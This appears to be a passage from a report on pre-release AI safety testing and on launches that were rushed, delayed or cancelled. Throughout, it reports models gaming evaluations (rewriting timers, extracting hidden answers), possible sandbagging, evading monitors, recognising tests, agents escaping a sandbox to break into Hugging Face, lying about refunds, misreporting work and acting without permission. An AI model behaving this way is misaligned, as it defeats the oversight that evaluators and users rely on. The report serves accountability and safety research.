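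METR wrote that it had tested o3 in a relatively short time and only with simple agent scaffolds, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test...*. It expected that more elicitation would produce higher scores. Even with this limited testing, METR estimated that o3 could complete half of the tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, which was better than any other public model and ahead of METR's projections.

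During the three weeks of testing, o3 also tried to cheat in about 1% of its attempts at METR's tasks. One task was to make a piece of code run faster on a graphics chip. In five of 24 runs, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring, for instance by rewriting the timer so that the code appeared to finish almost at once. Three weeks was enough time to establish that the model did this because the transcripts contained the evidence.

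It was much harder to establish that o3 was not sandbagging, or deliberately hiding its abilities. METR saw no sign of this in the model's outputs, but said that outputs might not reveal it. Detecting sandbagging reliably would probably require seeing the model's internal reasoning. More days with the same access wouldn't have solved that problem. METR also said that testing a fully trained model could provide only limited assurance, and suggested testing models during development.

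### Tests of versions that nobody released

Evaluators who get early access to a model often test a different version from the one the public will use. METR tested earlier checkpoints of o3, although OpenAI says it gave its outside assessors both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates. METR also had an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 during its seven days of testing.

OpenAI's own hacking tests of o1-preview show how much this can matter. The company first tested a near-final version that already had its safety training, giving it 12 attempts at each challenge. It later ran the final version on the same challenges:

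| Level of challenge | Near-final version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| High school | 26.7% | 43.0% |
| University | 0% | 0% |
| Professional | 2.5% | 7.3% |

The final version solved nearly three times as many professional challenges as the one tested first. OpenAI didn't use the high-school challenges in its risk assessments. It judged that o1-preview did not meet its threshold for medium risk, which seems right for a model that failed more than nine in ten professional challenges. But an increase that large could move a model from just below a threshold to above it. OpenAI had time to repeat the test and published both results, but an outside evaluator can't repeat a test after its access has ended.

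The full o1 model, which followed in December 2024, caused more confusion. The US and UK institutes tested it together before release, and US AISI and UK AISI (2024) describe their subject as "a version of" o1. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) uses the same phrase for what the institutes tested. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, complained that most of the testing in the card wasn't of o1, and that he had written a full draft before finding this out. He also thought the scores on many of OpenAI's tests were too low to take seriously, even for a weaker checkpoint. METR, whose results looked more worrying, had also tested an earlier checkpoint, though Mowshowitz assumed it had worked with the final model.

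Evaluators who start early could deal with much of this problem by briefly checking the final version, and the UK institute did something like this for Opus 4.6. But such a check can show only that the evaluator's existing tests still give similar results.

### Time pressure in the tests of Claude Opus 4.6

In a short section of the Opus 4.6 system card headed "On evaluation integrity under time pressure", Anthropic disclosed that its staff had relied heavily on Opus 4.6 itself to debug the software that tested it. The model also analysed results and fixed problems. The staff used it this way because they were short of time and it was a very good programmer.

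This could give a model with hidden goals an opportunity to interfere with the tests. Anthropic did not think the risk was significant for Opus 4.6, because it believed its normal training was unlikely to produce a model with dangerous and coherent goals of its own, and it had found no evidence of any. But it expected the problem to grow as models improve and schedules stay tight, because staff may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

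The second of Anthropic's reasons is a little circular. Some of the evidence that Opus 4.6 was trustworthy came from tests that ran on software it had helped to maintain. Anthropic also found that Opus 4.6 was better than earlier models at carrying out suspicious side tasks without alerting automated monitors. However, a version of the older Opus 4.5 conducted and graded the main behavioural tests, and people reviewed many of the transcripts. Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to have rigged its own evaluation. A more realistic worry is an ordinary bug that nobody had time to spot, which could distort a result in either direction.

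Automation did help Anthropic search faster. In one investigation, it launched 20 AI auditors at once, collected their findings, had a model propose 20 new lines of inquiry, and launched another 20 auditors to follow them. It repeated this about 50 times. The auditors found that Opus 4.6 reliably refused plain requests for instructions to make illegal drugs, but sometimes complied when the request used molecular formulas or looked like an advanced exam question. Each round built on the last, much as a human evaluator's would, so this kind of automation can shorten elicitation itself. OpenAI's argument about efficiency is therefore stronger in 2026 than it was in April 2025, at least for weaknesses that an AI auditor can recognise.

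The UK institute also produced useful results in three working days. It already had tasks for checking whether a model would sabotage AI safety research, and had run them on two earlier models. It found no sabotage by Opus 4.6, and reported that the model refused to help with safety research in 26% of interactions, compared with 62% for Sonnet 4.5 and 60% for Opus 4.5. Evaluators can get a useful answer within days when they have a ready-made test and earlier results to compare against.

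The finding of no sabotage was weaker. The institute noted that a model might sabotage research extremely rarely, or only when confident of getting away with it. The tests covered a limited number of scenarios and did not cover other ways a model could cause harm. More days would have allowed more scenarios, but would have helped less with the model's ability to recognise tests. When asked, it recognised single test conversations as tests 45.5% of the time, compared with 15% or less for the two earlier models.

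Apollo Research had the same difficulty and gave no formal assessment, because the model kept mentioning the tests and better experiments would have taken significant time to develop. Apollo first got access 12 days before the launch, and Chen reports that Apollo indicated its actual testing window was shorter.

Apollo declined to report simply that its preliminary testing had found no egregious misbehaviour. That was true, but many readers would have taken it as a pass, although the null result was only weak evidence.

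Two other findings depended more on the kind of test than on its length. Anthropic ran a small set of trial investigations in which the model operated ordinary desktop programs, and Opus 4.6 wrote detailed instructions in a spreadsheet for making mustard gas. Opus 4.5 showed similar weaknesses in the same trial. That model had been on sale since November, so testers could have found the problem before its launch if they had had the right test. It is unknown whether a deadline was the reason they didn't have it.

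Andon Labs made the other finding while measuring how well Opus 4.6 could run a simulated vending-machine business. The model fixed prices with competitors and lied to customers about refunds. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise profits, so it isn't clear how it would behave with milder ones. Still, Andon's test of ability found misconduct that a sabotage test isn't designed to detect.

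The public also had to wait for part of the safety case for Opus 4.6. When Anthropic released Opus 4.5, it promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage for every more capable model, so that it wouldn't have to decide, on difficult and subjective evidence, whether a model had crossed its threshold for automating AI research. The report had to identify the main risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explain how the company had reduced them. Anthropic said at the launch of Opus 4.6 that it had prepared the model's report and would publish it shortly afterwards. The company's leaders could therefore have used the report in deciding whether to release the model, but outsiders couldn't examine it until people were already using the model.

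### GPT-5.6 Sol: good access, no firm measurement

In June 2026, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with much better access than it had to o1-preview. It had access to the final version of the model, another version that OpenAI called "railfree", and the model's raw reasoning. OpenAI also supplied a guide to setting the model up with its own coding tools and answered questions about risk inside the company. But METR still could not produce a measurement it trusted, because the model cheated too much.

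METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half of the time. During the tests, the model looked for faults in the test software and used methods that the instructions prohibited. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would have to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic scaffold.

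The estimate depended almost entirely on what METR did with those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | — |

None of these methods is satisfactory. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly, so counting every such attempt as a failure probably understates its ability. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding them left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The choice had mattered much less for o3, which cheated in about 1% of attempts.

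METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on the general trend in AI abilities and on OpenAI's own scores from other tests. OpenAI also had a legal right to block conclusions that depended on confidential information. METR said that the company's review had not changed its conclusions, but that the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

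More time might have helped somewhat. METR could have closed the loopholes in its tasks, reworded the instructions, which it thought affected the rate of cheating, and run the tests again. But the model could have found new loopholes after each fix, and no amount of testing time would have resolved METR's deeper worry. METR found it reassuring that the model misbehaved openly enough for OpenAI to notice. If a later model misbehaved less, training might have fixed the problem, or the model might have learned to avoid detection. METR thought evaluators could not distinguish these possibilities with a traditional test before release, because they would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

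### The benefits and costs of a longer window

Charnock and colleagues describe what the same number of evaluators could do with more time. In one to three weeks, evaluators can apply existing benchmarks and basic attacks, and will often find only the obvious weaknesses. They usually can't design a new test, build a scaffold for the model, or repeat a test that went wrong. With more time, they can do all three and run each test enough times to get reliable statistics. Charnock and colleagues expect this to reduce both false alarms and missed dangers, because evaluators can check a surprising result before reporting it.

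This argument is based on how evaluators work and supported by examples, not by a measurement of how much more they find with more time. It fits well with the o1-preview case, where adapting the scaffold changed the result, and with Apollo's account of Opus 4.6. The GPT-5.6 Sol case suggests that more time helps less when the existing tests no longer work and nobody yet knows how to build better ones.

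Longer windows also create problems for the developer. Its staff have to supervise access and answer questions, the risk of a leak may rise, and the launch may be delayed. Charnock and colleagues add that a model can change considerably during the 20 business days that a European code of practice treats as appropriate for most evaluations, so evaluators may spend the early part of a long window testing a version that is later replaced. They think companies can manage most of the burden with methods that other industries already use, such as appointing one person to deal with the evaluators.

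Evaluators may also get less testing done in a fixed number of days as models improve. METR estimated o3's time horizon at about an hour and a half, and GPT-5.6 Sol's at 11.3 hours on the lowest of its three estimates. The figures come from different versions of METR's test suite, so they show the change only roughly. Writing an 11-hour task for a skilled person and checking it for loopholes takes much longer than doing the same for a 90-minute task. Evaluators can do this work before they receive the model if they correctly guess how capable it will be.

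## AI releases that went ahead despite warnings or thin testing

To tell whether a company ignored its testers' findings, we need to know what people inside the company knew before a particular release, who made the decision, and what happened afterwards. The length of the testing period isn't enough. Since 2024, critics have accused AI companies of rushing tests or overriding a warning before releasing several models. Most of the well-documented cases involve OpenAI, partly because its staff have talked to reporters and resigned in public. These cases don't show that OpenAI is more careless than its rivals, or how often such releases happen, because uneventful releases don't lead to leaks.

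### One week to test GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a model that handles speech and images as well as text, on 13 May 2024. The launch was the company's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had promised the White House in 2023 that it would test new models for dangers such as help with bioweapons or cyberattacks.

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported (in a story reprinted by the Sun Journal) that OpenAI's leaders had set the May launch date and that some of the safety team felt pressured to speed through the new tests to meet it. The Post cited three people who spoke anonymously because they feared retaliation, one of whom said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before testing began, and testers fitted the evaluations into a single week despite complaints from employees.

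A representative of the preparedness team, which ran the tests, defended them to the newspaper, also anonymously. He agreed that they had taken one week and that the timing had been "squeezed", but said a week was enough to complete them. The critics and the representative disagree about whether the tests were long enough, but they agree on the duration, so it is about as well established as a press report can make it.

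The representative also said that he saw in April that time would be short, and agreed a fallback plan with company leaders, including Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. By his account, the team began rehearsing a few weeks before the launch so that it could start testing as soon as the model arrived. It booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, and warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have limited time to analyse the results.

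The fallback plan was sensible because it let managers act on a bad result without cancelling a launch, which they find hard to do. But it would have worked only if the old version didn't have the same problem as the new one. Otherwise, OpenAI would again have had to choose between keeping the launch date and acting on the finding. The rehearsals probably also saved a good deal of set-up time, though nobody can rehearse watching a new model fail and working out why, which is part of elicitation.

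Lindsey Held, an OpenAI spokesperson, was the only person at the company whom the newspaper quoted by name about the testing. She said that OpenAI "didn't cut corners on our safety process" but that the launch had been stressful for its teams. She added that the company had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work and had committed to allowing more time in future. The anonymous representative said the team's view afterwards was "Let's not do it again."

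The week covered only the tests for catastrophic risks, which were one part of the work. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* describes more than 100 outside red teamers from 29 countries, who between them spoke 45 languages. They worked in four phases, using an internal tool for the first three and the full iPhone app for the last. OpenAI could therefore truthfully say that it had tested GPT-4o extensively, even though its staff had rushed the most important tests. The last of the red teaming also took place after the launch, too late to affect the release decision.

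The short week of testing in May 2024 probably didn't miss a serious danger of the kind the tests were looking for. Employees had expected the model to pass, and OpenAI rated it medium risk overall, which its rules allowed it to release. The company didn't treat any model as highly capable in biology until ChatGPT agent in July 2025, by which time it had released several models stronger than this one. The case is much stronger evidence that a launch date can cut testing short than that the shorter testing let a danger through.

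### Resignations around the launch

Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on controlling future AI systems, resigned days after the GPT-4o launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". As a senior insider speaking under his own name, he is a better witness to the company's priorities than an anonymous source. But his criticism was general, and he did not say that GPT-4o had failed a test. According to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024), he wanted the company to put more effort into preparing for the next generations of models, including security and monitoring.

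William Saunders, a former research engineer, described "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet a shipping date. He had left in February 2024, about three months before GPT-4o launched, so his remark is not direct evidence about that week in May, but it suggests that the problem was older than GPT-4o.

OpenAI's leaders replied to Leike that they did not yet know when more capable models would reach the company's safety bar, and that "it's ok if that pushes out release timelines." Outsiders could check OpenAI's later conduct against this statement and Held's promise of more time. Less than a year later, the Financial Times reported on the testing of o3, and Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* compared the case with GPT-4o.

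### Later court claims about GPT-4o

In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who had confided in ChatGPT for months. They allege that OpenAI brought the launch forward to get ahead of Google, which was about to present new AI products, and so compressed months of planned safety testing into one week. They also allege that chief executive Sam Altman personally overruled safety staff who asked for more time. Seven more lawsuits, filed in California that November, made similar claims about the testing. OpenAI denied responsibility for Adam's death and argued that he had misused the product.

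The Raines' allegations as plaintiffs are not sworn testimony, and they could not see what happened inside OpenAI. Their account of the single week closely follows the Washington Post's, so it shouldn't count as a second source. Their claim about Altman goes further than the Post's reporting. It would matter a great deal if documents or sworn testimony supported it, because it would show that a named executive chose the release date over a specific request for more testing.

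Even if every allegation about the schedule is true, it is harder to show that the schedule led to the harm. The rushed tests were for catastrophic risks, which OpenAI defined as severe harm to many people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A chatbot could have passed all of them and still responded badly to one distressed teenager over months of conversation.

More time could have helped only if OpenAI had used it to build a different test. A year after GPT-4o came out, the company still had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. It had evidently not made this a priority. The May 2024 deadline can't explain a delay of a whole year, though a long run of deadlines might explain part of it.

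### The update that flattered its users

OpenAI had no test for sycophancy when it released an update to GPT-4o in April 2025. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions late that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

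The best source on what happened is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a review published a week after the release. It is unusually candid, but it is the company's own account and doesn't name the people who made the decision.

According to the review, the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately. One was a new training reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This signal probably favoured agreeable answers, because people sometimes prefer to hear that they are right. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

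Before release, OpenAI put the update through four kinds of check:

| Check | What it covered | What it indicated |
|---|---|---|
| Automated evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality | Generally good |
| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model felt in use | Some testers thought it slightly "off" |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | Nothing that blocked the launch |
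| A/B test | Reactions of a small group of real users | Users seemed to like it |

OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the Model Spec, its published guide to how its models should behave, discouraged sycophancy. The company also had research projects on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but none of that work had become part of the checks before launch. The expert testers didn't explicitly mention sycophancy, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style.

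The update had scored well, but a few experts had a bad feeling about it, and the company then had to decide whether to hold it back. It released the update because of users' positive reactions and later called this "the wrong call". In a blog post the day the review appeared, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) said he thought the biggest mistake was letting the automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the experts.

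OpenAI writes near the start of the review that it "didn't catch this before launch". Nobody had diagnosed the sycophancy, but testers had noticed a symptom and the company had weighed it before going ahead, so the statement is a little generous as a description of the whole episode. The managers in effect asked whether vague unease was enough to stop a launch. NASA's managers had put much the same burden on the Challenger engineers, though with far more at stake.

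A longer A/B test might not have helped. The test measured whether people liked the answers, and a flattering model is likely to do well on that. Ten times as many users might only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion. OpenAI could have measured something more useful, such as whether the model still disagreed with people who were mistaken. The only clear use for more time would have been to give the testers another few days to work out what was bothering them.

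Nothing suggests that a deadline forced the decision, and OpenAI's review mentions none. The company had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, so it could have held the update for a month without embarrassment. Such releases were also routine, as OpenAI had already made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in under a year. It seems to have launched this one because it normally launched updates that scored well.

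The review also describes how OpenAI used its tests for problems such as hallucination (making things up) and deception more to track progress than to block launches. Even a tester who had clearly documented deception would have had no formal power to stop the release. OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the only evidence was a tester's judgement and the A/B results looked good. It also planned to add sycophancy tests and, for some releases, an early trial with volunteers.

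### Models released before their safety reports

A company can also launch a model on time by publishing its safety report afterward. Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI drew criticism for this in 2025. OpenAI had earlier published GPT-4o's safety report, called a system card, nearly three months after the model's launch.

| Model | Launch | Safety report |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | August 2024 |
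| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | Mid-April 2025 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | No system card |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 |

Google said that Gemini 2.5 Pro was still an experimental release, that it had tested the model for safety, and that it would publish the documentation when the model became generally available. The public could already use the experimental version. Google published the first report about three weeks after the launch, and several AI policy researchers complained that it contained too little detail to judge the tests. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking transparency commitments it had made at an international summit in Seoul. Google said it was honoring those commitments.

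OpenAI chose not to publish a system card for GPT-4.1, rather than publishing one late. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the model would not get one because it was not a frontier model. OpenAI argued that GPT-4.1 was less capable than models it had already assessed. This is a reasonable argument about dangerous abilities but a weaker one about behaviour, because a less capable model can still behave worse. SplxAI, a company that tests AI products, soon reported that GPT-4.1 strayed off topic and allowed misuse more often than GPT-4o in its simulations. OpenAI put some safety scores for the model on a web page a month after the launch.

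xAI released Grok 4 with no safety report at all. Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, called this reckless, and Boaz Barak, who worked on safety at OpenAI, also criticised it. Both worked for competitors, though Marks acknowledged that the other companies' practices had problems as well. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said that the company had in fact tested the model for dangerous abilities. The report that xAI published six weeks later supports him. It also gave scores above those of human experts on some biology tests, and described filters meant to block requests about biological and chemical weapons.

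Without a report, outsiders can't tell whether a company skipped testing or tested without publishing the results. During those six weeks, nobody outside xAI could check how thoroughly the company had searched for risks or whether its filters suited the risks it had found. By the time the report came out, xAI had already made the decision that the report was supposed to explain.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing safeguards

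On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. It was the first model that the company treated as having high cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework, its own safety rules. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, said that this rating required OpenAI to have safeguards against misalignment, in case the model deceived its developers or sabotaged their work. The group said that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards, and had therefore also broken a new California law that requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks.

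OpenAI told Fortune it was confident it had complied with its framework. It said the wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require those safeguards only when a model combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It judged from indirect tests that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy. The model did have protections against misuse by human hackers. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode had read the documents and didn't think they were ambiguous.

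If the Midas Project read the framework correctly, OpenAI waived a requirement, but under OpenAI's reading the requirement never applied. A company that finds its rule unclear would do better to rewrite it before the launch, because a later clarification can look like an excuse. OpenAI's reading also relied heavily on its autonomy tests, and a null result from indirect tests is weak grounds for dropping a safeguard.

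It is unknown whether the release schedule affected OpenAI's decision to launch GPT-5.3-Codex without the disputed safeguards. OpenAI released the model on the same day that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which suggests that the two companies were competing for attention. But OpenAI said the safeguards weren't required, so it might have left them out even if it had launched a month later.

### David Robinson's resignation

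In October 2026 David Robinson explained in The Atlantic why he had quit OpenAI. He had spent three and a half years at the company and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier launches, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'* (2026). Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants* reports that he had also led the drafting of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

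He complained that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without the care he believed was needed. He also objected to its policy of iterative deployment, in which it releases a system and strengthens the safeguards as problems emerge. He thought this approach had worked well for weaker models but was now too dangerous, and that AI companies should adopt the layered safeguards and slow planning of nuclear power and aviation.

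Robinson's main examples, however, were not public launches. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he pointed to OpenAI's failure to stop its AI from going rogue during testing. In July 2026 the company had disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) notes that OpenAI had deliberately left its safeguards off for that test. A later launch date wouldn't have prevented the break-in, and longer testing without better containment might have given the agents more opportunities. Robinson blamed such mistakes on "the speed and flexibility with which people operate", a criticism of the company's whole way of working.

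Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* points out that Robinson was neither a programmer nor a data scientist. His team explained the technical staff's work to the public. He is therefore a weaker witness on how dangerous a model is, but he was in an excellent position to see whether the safety reports were rushed. His account would be more useful for judging the effect of deadlines if it named a launch and a finding that OpenAI had set aside to release the model on time.

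OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". This claim had some support, because OpenAI had paused training that September and, in the week of Robinson's essay, shelved a launch after the model failed the company's own safety tests.

### Three dismissed researchers

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, at around the same time. This dispute and Robinson's were about different things.

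The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers over an alleged leak. In its first statement, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026), OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", but didn't specify the information. The researchers then gave their own account in a letter to the company's safety oversight groups, and OpenAI defended the dismissals again on 9 October. Chan's Associated Press report that day, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), covered both sides.

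Korbak said he had been told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to keep AI systems monitorable, and according to the letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believed that OpenAI had fired all three "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation". OpenAI denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, and said it could not do its work without a high degree of trust.

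Neither side said a release schedule was involved. Balesni's reference to OpenAI's near-term interests could include a launch date, but it could equally mean reputation or secrecy, and the public accounts don't connect the dismissals to a particular model's release. Outsiders also can't tell who is right about the information, because OpenAI hasn't described it and the researchers say they were told little.

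The case still matters for external testing, because an evaluator with three weeks and a helpful contact inside the company may learn more than one with three months and nobody willing to answer questions. The researchers feared that how OpenAI communicated about the dismissals would discourage open disagreement on safety. If they were right, employees may now be more guarded with outside evaluators. OpenAI's plan to embed METR and other evaluators in the company should help, if employees feel free to talk to them.

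### Missed, waived or not yet written up

Some of these cases don't fit neatly into one category, and the two personnel disputes didn't involve a release. The remaining cases can be grouped roughly as follows.

| Release | What went wrong | Was a launch date to blame? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Rushed tests, with no dangerous ability known to have been missed | Yes, for the rush |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Sycophancy missed, testers' doubts overruled | No sign of it |
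| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 | Report published after launch | Possibly |
| GPT-4.1 | No system card, by choice | No sign of it |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Requirement waived, if the critics are right | Unknown |

None of these releases proves that launch dates cause companies to waive known problems. The strongest evidence of deadline pressure comes from May 2024, when the launch date clearly compressed the tests, but nobody has shown that those tests missed a danger they were designed to find. OpenAI's decision to overrule its own testers in April 2025 is the strongest evidence of an ignored warning, but the company had no public deadline to meet.

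That could be because it rarely happens, or because the proof would be in internal messages, where a manager might say that a problem was serious but the release date couldn't move. The lawsuits over GPT-4o may eventually reveal some of those messages, since a court can order OpenAI to produce documents and make its executives answer questions under oath.

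## AI releases that were delayed or restricted on safety grounds

In 2026 Anthropic kept a finished model from the public for months, OpenAI delayed one launch and cancelled another, and the US government held up models from both companies. OpenAI also paused some of its training twice. Launch dates clearly don't always take priority over safety, but accidents prompted some of these decisions, and few of them required a company to miss a date it had announced.

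| What stopped | What prompted it | Who decided | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| General release of Claude Mythos Preview | Hacking ability | Anthropic | At least 4 months |
| Release of GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable | — | US government | — |
| Some of OpenAI's frontier training | Break-in at Hugging Face | OpenAI | 2 weeks, longer for the largest run |
| Release of GPT-6 Astra | Tests of hacking ability | OpenAI | Launch came 27 days after the warning |
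| Training of OpenAI's most capable models | A model's unauthorised internet access | OpenAI | 11 days |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Tests of honesty and obedience to limits | OpenAI | Cancelled |

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's staff began using Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. The model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that Anthropic decided against a general release and gave access only to a limited number of outside partners, through Project Glasswing. The public still couldn't use the model four months after staff got it, according to *Beware delaying public deployment*, a post from the forecasting group AI Futures Project.

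Anthropic voluntarily held Mythos back from general sale for several months. It could still use the model for its own work, so it lost less by waiting. According to the post, Mythos posed no significant risk of global catastrophe, and Anthropic should probably have released it soon after training, partly because withholding a model can raise risk.

Anthropic's restriction of Mythos is good evidence that a company will hold back a valuable product because of the product's capabilities. It is weaker evidence of how deadlines affect such decisions, because Anthropic doesn't seem to have promised a release date. The restriction also applied only to outsiders. If Mythos had tended to use its hacking skills without permission, Anthropic's own systems would have been exposed from February.

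### Limits set by the US government

The AI Futures Project's post also describes how the US government placed export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable to delay its deployment and restricted the public release of GPT-5.6. The export controls may also have delayed Fable's use inside Anthropic, but they didn't delay its development. The post doesn't connect either restriction to a particular test result. The limits on GPT-5.6 were temporary, since OpenAI was offering GPT-5.6 Sol to customers by early September.

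These cases are weak evidence of how companies weigh a warning against a launch date, because the companies didn't make the choice. But American developers evidently don't have full control over their launch dates.

### GPT-6 Astra and the "Critical" rating

GPT-6 Astra is the clearest example of a test that changed a release. In early August 2026, a few days of internal evaluations showed large gains in the model's hacking ability. On 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule out a "Critical" rating for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a broad goal.

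OpenAI informed the public the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company paused any internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules and expanded its testing of the safeguards. It also voluntarily told the White House that it would delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The release date had been unclear before then, so outsiders can't calculate how long the launch was delayed.

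On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating, the first the company had given. In expert-led tests, Astra had built an attack that took control of a computer when its browser opened a file. OpenAI also said its safeguards were now good enough for release. In tests that tried to get round its hacking restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had also built traps based on the Hugging Face break-in. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went after forbidden systems in about half of these tests, while Astra never did.

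The trap results are encouraging, though a model that detected the trap would also have scored zero. OpenAI launched the model on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement. It had found the problem early enough to spend those weeks on new safeguards, and it had no public launch date to meet.

OpenAI first gave Astra to a limited set of organisations and planned to open it to all paying ChatGPT users "over the coming days", according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. More substantially, the launch version refused advanced hacking tasks, such as writing a program to prove that a flaw is exploitable. A small group of testers got fuller access, which OpenAI planned to expand over the following weeks.

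OpenAI spent some money and lost some goodwill by being cautious. It had to run extra monitoring whenever customers used Astra with tools, and it warned that this monitoring would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. Many subscribers couldn't use the model at first, and Sam Altman apologised for a "messy rollout", according to the design firm ZURB. Altman also mentioned a problem with publishing the launch post, so safety wasn't the only cause of the mess.

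### The cancelled launch of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but announced on 28 September that it would not release the model. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that researchers had raised concerns during internal testing. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that GPT-6.1 was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to continue without permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

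OpenAI intended to drop the model and work on the safety of later ones, though some reports called this a delay. The finding came only days or weeks before the planned launch. OpenAI gave up the release, whereas Anthropic published a warning and went ahead with Claude Opus 4.6.

OpenAI gave up less by cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra than it might have, because customers already had new models to buy. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, noted that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, the week before. Safety and product quality were also both reasons to cancel, since few people want an assistant that misreports its work. A company would find it harder to cancel a model with a dangerous ability that customers would pay for.

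OpenAI announced the delay a day before an AI meeting at the White House and Altman's keynote speech at OpenAI's developer conference, according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). The company gave up a good opportunity to promote the model at the conference, but the timing also gave it a chance to look responsible just before the White House meeting.

Outside experts broadly welcomed the cancellation. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of Oxford University said that outsiders needed a way to find out how companies made such decisions. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's compared releasing the model to selling a car whose brakes sometimes fail, but added that the published information wasn't enough to tell how likely the model was to cause harm.

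### Training pauses after accidents

OpenAI's two training pauses are weaker evidence about pre-deployment evaluation because they were prompted by incidents rather than scheduled tests. The first followed the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. OpenAI immediately stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It then restored this work in stages as it tightened security.

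OpenAI halted reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, according to its 18 August post *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. The 18 August post also cites Astra's early test results as a reason for slowing down, but *Path to Astra* attributes the two-week pause to the break-in.

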